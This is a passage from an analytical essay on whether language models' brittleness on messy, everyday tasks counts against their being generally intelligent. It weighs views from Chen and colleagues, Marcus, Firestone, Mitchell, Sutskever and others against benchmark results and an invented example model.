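| Almost all cognitive tasks | Not explicitly | No | Probably, unless errands count as many separate tasks |
| Relative to a mix of tasks | If the mix includes it | If the mix includes it | Yes for clean problems, no for errands |

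On the ten-part score, excellent written work might earn Larch full marks in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, which together are worth only 40 of the 100 points. A model with the same written results could score much higher if it also had good vision and a working long-term memory, even if it were no better at errands.

Both DeepMind schemes require knowing how often people would fail the same errands, and nobody has published that figure. Without human scores, Larch's 60% on errands and the three points it loses to typos don't show how it compares with people.

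The reasons for the failures matter too. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and some of Larch's failed errands might only be omissions, like the unnamed files in the ShellBench dinner task. If one more line of instructions would fix most of these, Larch has the ability but doesn't use it by default. If Larch would still pay the old invoice after a reminder to check for a newer one, that failure is much better evidence that it lacks an ability.

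## Whether brittleness counts against general intelligence

If Larch, the invented model, still paid Marlow Print's old invoice after a reminder to look for a newer one, many people would conclude that it was not generally intelligent. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system with general intelligence keeps its abilities when conditions are untidy or unfamiliar.
2. Language models often lose theirs in such conditions.
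3. Therefore, language models do not have general intelligence.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce the arrival of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with the real-world flexibility that has historically been central to the idea of AGI.

The conclusion follows only if both premises allow the same loss of performance. A bookkeeper makes more mistakes when she is tired or the phone keeps ringing, so a rule that allowed no loss would exclude people. If the rule allows some loss, a critic has to show that models lose more than that. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts at ShellBench's cluttered tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to stray spaces on Brittlebench. There are no human scores on the same items for comparison.

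The second premise can also go out of date. METR found that models improved about as fast on its messier tasks as on its tidier ones, so evidence about 2025 models may not hold for models from late 2026.

### How much has to carry over

Chen and colleagues, who hold that current models are generally intelligent, reject a strict version of the first premise. According to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor mastery of every task, because no person has either. They look for competence across many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them.

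They also rank the evidence by how demanding it is. The lowest level is ordinary literacy and conversation, the middle level is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February 2026, they judged that the best models had reached the middle level. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they added that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

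Much of this evidence comes from clean questions such as olympiad problems, which are precise, complete and free of clutter. The middle level also includes practical reasoning, such as choosing between two invoices, for which the evidence is weaker. A critic can agree that a general system may make mistakes and still ask why so many of them occur in ordinary office work.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defended a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They argued that models were already general because they could deal with a wide range of topics, tasks and languages, handle images and sound as well as text, and learn a new task from a description or a few examples. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable by later standards. In their view, fixing every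 flaw would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

The ENIAC comparison helps separate the range of what a machine can do from how reliably it does it. But a burnt-out vacuum tube did not leave ENIAC permanently unable to do one kind of calculation. Astra's failures on ShellBench were more systematic. About two thirds of them were on tasks where it failed all three attempts, which could mean that some of those tasks are outside the range of what it can do.

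The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), sets a higher standard. He wants an AGI to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. He discusses experiments by Apple researchers with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A version of Claude solved the puzzle less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. Giving models the method to follow did not help. Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight discs, but he doesn't think this excuses the models, because people often fail for lack of memory, which computers have in abundance.

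With $n$ discs, the puzzle takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight. A model that solved seven discs 80% of the time, making mistakes at a constant rate, would get about 99.8% of its moves right and should solve eight discs about 64% of the time. Occasional slips at that rate therefore can't explain a drop to almost zero. The model may have lost track of the method, given up, or reached a limit on the length of its answer. Failure caused by a length limit would not be evidence about its intelligence. Some readers replied that other models had solved eight or nine discs for them.

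Marcus's standard is sensible for a system that will run a power grid, but it is a standard for usefulness. A person who can't solve the eight-disc puzzle still has general intelligence, so failing the puzzle isn't enough to show that a model lacks general intelligence.

### Autonomy and a body

Chen and colleagues also deny that general intelligence requires autonomy. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, a Daily Nous reader, thought this argument far too hasty. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between areas, form new goals in response to new situations, and pursue them adaptively. If so, an oracle doesn't qualify however good its answers are, and Chen and colleagues have merely assumed that it does.

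Conner is right that the comparison isn't an argument, but agents already do part of what he asks. The owners of the Stockholm café gave the agent that ran it one broad goal, and it worked out for itself that it needed electricity, staff and a permit. Most employees also get their main goals from somebody else. Requiring a system to choose its ultimate goals would be much stricter, and it is unclear why choosing them should be a matter of intelligence.

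The failures still count against general intelligence even if it doesn't require autonomy. The office manager could describe both Marlow Print invoices to an oracle and ask which one to pay. If the oracle chose the wrong one, it would make the same mistake as the agent without taking any action.

On whether general intelligence requires a body, Chen and colleagues point out that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner objects that Hawking did have a body, and that an intelligent alien might still lack general intelligence. As he understands it, the argument for requiring a body is that general intelligence requires receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it. If that is the argument, the ARC-AGI-3 results count in the models'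 favour, because the best models learned the rules of unfamiliar games from feedback without a body.

Daniel Story's objection to their definition is harder to answer. When critics say that some cognitive tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues call this a human-centred bias. Story replies that a definition based on what humans can do is itself human-centred. Chen and colleagues could say that "almost all" leaves room to exclude physical tasks, but then they need a reason for excluding those and not others, such as sorting a folder of old emails. Without one, they would be calling human tasks a biased test only when models do badly on them.

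### Failures that hide an ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses infants to show why the difference matters. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when researchers put on a puppet show, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

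A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up among people don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar, which made it much more likely that he lacked the ability.

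Firestone applies the same reasoning to programs that label images. One such program, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently called a pattern of grey bars a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from some of the same labels, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. But other failures persisted under fair testing. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than guessing when they had to say whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial.

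Some failures of language models are caused by how they are tested. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the harness kept its earlier reasoning, so the lower score was mostly due to the harness discarding that reasoning. Some early tests also marked a correct answer wrong because it didn't begin with the expected text.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe three ways in which something other than missing competence can make a model fail:

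- **Extra demands.** A test may require a skill it isn't meant to measure. Some models do badly when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, yet give the correct sentence the higher probability. They know the grammar but have trouble answering questions about it.
- **Too little computation.** A model that must answer at once may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out its reasoning, much as a student may need pen and paper.
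- **Interference.** A model may have a sound general method and also a rival habit that sometimes overrides it. Small networks trained on a type of arithmetic, for example, can learn a general method while memorised answers still get in its way.

It can be hard to decide whether a task demands something beyond the ability it is meant to test. Researchers found that models did worse at completing patterns of letters, such as ABC to ABE, when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without a programming tool. People also have to track positions, but they can look back at the alphabet as they do.

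Interference may also explain why models told people to walk to the car wash, since the models often seemed to have the relevant knowledge. To the objection that an ability which fails so easily is just fragile, Millière and Rathkopf answer that if researchers can isolate a working mechanism for it inside the model, the ability exists even when something suppresses its output.

This is a good defence of the claim that a model can do arithmetic, but a weaker one of the claim that it has general intelligence. Irrelevant details, such as a kiwi's small size or a stray invoice, are an extra demand in a test of subtraction, but handling them is part of what a test of general intelligence should measure. If such details regularly stop a model from using its sound method for working out a payment, that loss matters under the first premise. The defence works better for failures caused by a bad harness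 or an over-strict marking program, since those are not part of the task.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also do well on a test without having the competence the test is meant to measure. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that was very good at telling harmless skin lesions from cancerous ones. It had partly learned to look for rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of cancerous lesions.

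A good exam result means less for a model than for a person. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* relates the roboticist Rodney Brooks's point that a person who does one sophisticated task well can probably do many others, but that we can't infer the same about a machine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept a version of this, noting that developers often train a model narrowly for an exam and that passing a law exam doesn't qualify a model to be a lawyer.

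The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further, arguing on Daily Nous that no behaviour, however good, can prove intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could store a suitable reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people by their behaviour and should judge machines likewise. Maudlin replies that we also know other people have human brains. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that manufacturers have filled the shop with convincing imitations.

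The table shows that a system could, in principle, behave well without being intelligent. But its size makes it a poor guide to language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible messages of only 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model of ordinary size can't have stored replies to them all, so it has to work out most of its answers somehow. Maudlin knows that the table would be impossibly large and says this doesn't affect the principle. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller, which assumes that language models are unintelligent.

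In an earlier version of their article, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain that a look-up table for addition can't add numbers that aren't in the table, whereas a system with a general method can, even if its method is unlike a person's. Tests with altered and unfamiliar questions are therefore useful evidence about what goes on inside a model. The better a model does on questions it can't have seen, the less plausible it is that the model relies on stored answers.

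*Nature* published another objection to the commentary by Chen and colleagues. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that they wrongly treat people and language models as equally mysterious. Our concept of intelligence comes from people, and nobody fully understands how the human mind produces intelligent behaviour. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism already explains what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. He would accept that a system is AGI only on evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

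No computer could provide such evidence, because its program always explains its behaviour at some level. The standard is therefore nearly impossible to meet, although Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also explains very little about why it finds one proof and misses another. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, told Johnson that researchers still can't explain in detail how the models' abilities emerged.

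### Comparing mistakes with people's

Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories and biases and often state them with confidence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for forgetting this and judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière asks why researchers should dismiss people's mistakes as performance errors but treat models' mistakes as proof of incompetence. Researchers need a reason to treat the two differently.

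Assessments of models can also be too generous. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* objects that models have far more data, memory and energy than any person, so comparing their results directly is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that it can fly like a bird. This objection matters more if intelligence means doing much with little, as in Chollet's definition, than if the question is only which tasks a system can do.

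A fair comparison would give both people and models a clean and a messy version of the same tasks. Let $m_c$ and $m_u$ be the model's success rates on the clean and untidy versions, and $h_c$ and $h_u$ those of people. The loss that can't be put down to the tasks getting harder for everyone is then

$$B=(m_c-m_u)-(h_c-h_u).$$

Suppose Larch fell from 95% to 60% and people fell from 97% to 80%. Larch lost 35 points and people lost 17, so Larch's brittleness is the difference, 18 points. If people had fallen to 62%, they would also have lost 35 points, Larch would show no brittleness, and these tasks would not support the second premise.

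Even with equal scores, people and models might fail on different items. Let $c$ be the share of tasks on which a person and a model get the same result, both right or both wrong, and $c_0$ the share that chance alone would produce. A common measure of agreement is

$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}.$$

If a model and a person each fail 20 out of 100 tasks and their failures are unrelated, they should get the same result on 68. If 16 of the failed tasks are the same, they agree on 92, and $\kappa$, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.75. If they have no failed tasks in common, they agree on only 60, and $\kappa$ is −0.25. Their average scores are the same in both cases, but in the second the model's mistakes are unlike the person's.

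The evidence that people and models make the same mistakes is mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that they often made similar errors on everyday reasoning problems. In the Oxford medical trial, however, simulated and real patients did well in different scenarios. More than a quarter of the people asked the car wash question also chose to walk, though they were answering a quick online poll and may not have been trying very hard.

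A system's ability to predict its own errors also matters. A Daily Nous reader suggested that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her knowledge was thin, and that her actual errors would match, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. Mitchell likewise says that models lack a sense of when to be confident. "Completely unpredictable" is too strong, because in the French tests by Yu and colleagues, typing errors mostly changed answers where the model's two leading options had been nearly equal in probability. Those probabilities were therefore a usable sign of uncertainty, even if the models didn't express it to the user.

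A model that could identify its doubtful cases could flag them for the office manager and process the rest. With a model that failed just as often but was equally confident in every case, she would have to check everything. Similarly, if two bookkeepers had the same error rate, most employers would think the one who asked about doubtful cases had better judgement.

### Jaggedness and learning from practice

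Mitchell also argues that abilities are more uneven in models than in people. A person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, but a model can excel at one problem and fail another that looks much the same. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. She gives the kiwi problem as an example, although those results come from 2024 models.

Jaggedness alone doesn't show that a system lacks generality. How jagged a system looks depends on which tasks seem similar, and people judge that by what they find easy. A being that could multiply 12-digit numbers at a glance might think people very jagged, because they can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't do arithmetic that it finds simple. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest thinking of general intelligence as a scorecard with many entries, which allows for some low scores. Jaggedness does weaken any argument for generality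 based on a few impressive results, because it makes success on the tested tasks a poor guide to the untested ones.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, brings back the first. Sutskever wasn't sure how this was possible, but suspected that companies choose their training tasks with benchmarks in mind, and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

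Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first. He added that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply.

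Chen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, which doesn't change. But a slow learner will do worse in a job where the suppliers, software and rules keep changing, because they won't get ten years to practice for each new situation. The reply still has some force if developers can provide enough practice in advance. A student with 10,000 hours of practice in every school subject and every office job would rarely meet anything truly new.

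Sutskever gave examples and an analogy rather than a measurement, and some of the evidence since then goes against him. The best model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but by September GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than people on most levels. However, part of the improvement may have come from practice on similar games, much as the first student in Sutskever's analogy relied on practice.

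Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the strongest claim, that AGI is mathematically impossible. Training reduces a model's average error on $n$ examples,

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\ell$ measures the error. A small $\hat R$ predicts good results on new cases only if these resemble the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never settles into a fixed pattern, so that new cases will always differ from old ones in ways that no training data could capture.

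Landgrebe and Smith are right that a model trained on past examples isn't guaranteed to work when conditions change, but that doesn't mean it will fail. People also have only past experience to rely on in new situations. Anyone who argues that changing conditions make general intelligence impossible for anything that learns from examples would need to explain why this doesn't apply to people. Landgrebe and Smith also say that human intelligence is too complex a system to model. This may well rule out an exact copy of a person, but a machine could be generally intelligent without being one.

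### Proofs and physics problems

Landgrebe and Smith also distrust benchmark scores because the answers may have leaked into the training data. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them and signs that several models had memorized solutions. This is a fair criticism of many tests, but leaked answers can't explain how a model solved a problem that nobody had solved before.

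On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI began using the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute leaves it unclear how much of the idea came from the agents, but even working out a known idea at this level is far beyond most mathematicians.

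*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, of the kind that take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right (98%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to nearly 100%. Some correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

These results are very hard to reconcile with the view that models only recombine stored answers. The Navier–Stokes proof wasn't in the training data, whether or not producing it counts as interpolation. One commenter on Leiter Reports argued that models can interpolate between things they have seen but can't go beyond them. Another replied that the difference is hard even to define with data this complex, and that almost any new input counts as going beyond.

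But the problems were also very clean. Mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem exactly, and a program could check the proof. Chandra and colleagues chose well-defined calculations with definite answers. Neither case involved anything like an out-of-date supplier list or a request that left out important information. The first premise mentions both untidy and unfamiliar conditions, and the 2026 results suggest that models cope much better with unfamiliar conditions than with untidy ones.

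| | Familiar kind of task | Unfamiliar kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| **Tidy** | Exam questions: usually excellent | Navier–Stokes, ARC-AGI-3: excellent in the best models |
| **Untidy** | ShellBench errands: the best models pass about six attempts in ten | Starting a business in 77 hours: all 15 lost money |

The table can't show that untidiness is the cause. The tasks in the bottom row also give slower and vaguer feedback, and few people would have made a profit in 77 hours either. Mathematical research is also messy in places. The agents had to choose between approaches, find their own mistakes and abandon failed lines of attack. They could handle a lot of mess they had created themselves, at least when they had a reliable way to check the result.

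The achievements in mathematics and physics show one kind of generality, the ability to reason about problems that are new to everyone. They give much less reason to expect that a model will notice which of two invoices is out of date. The contrast seems so strange because a brilliant mathematician who came to work for the publisher would almost certainly notice.

### Three different conclusions

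People who agree about all these results may still disagree about what follows, partly because they don't distinguish between three conclusions: that models aren't generally intelligent, that they are generally intelligent but unreliable, and that they have a kind of general intelligence unlike people's. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* commentary, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so models may have it in one sense and not in another.

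The case that models aren't general would be strongest if they failed whole kinds of ordinary task however often they tried, even with a good harness and a clear reminder of what to look for. Like Nim, they would have had every reasonable chance to show the ability. Training would provide another test. If practice with conflicting invoices didn't help the model handle conflicting medical records or travel bookings, it would have learned separate tricks.

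If models are general but unreliable, they should sometimes succeed on nearly every kind of task, and reminders, checks or a second attempt should remove most of their failures. In three attempts at each ShellBench task, Astra had mixed results on about a quarter of the tasks, which looks like unreliability, but it failed another quarter every time. Adding an instruction such as "name every file you relied on" and rerunning the tasks it always failed would help show how many of those failures a reminder can prevent.

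The best evidence that models have an alien kind of general intelligence would be a model that did as well as people on a wide range of messy tasks but failed on different ones, giving a $\kappa$ near zero. Researchers would also want to find methods inside the model that were unlike human ones but worked on new cases. Without broad success, strange mistakes would be equally good evidence that the model had no general intelligence.

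A model could also be both unreliable and unlike people, which would be awkward for the publisher. Offices have long had protections against human typing errors and theft, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. An agent that enters every figure correctly but pays the same small invoice twice after a time-out could get past all these protections.
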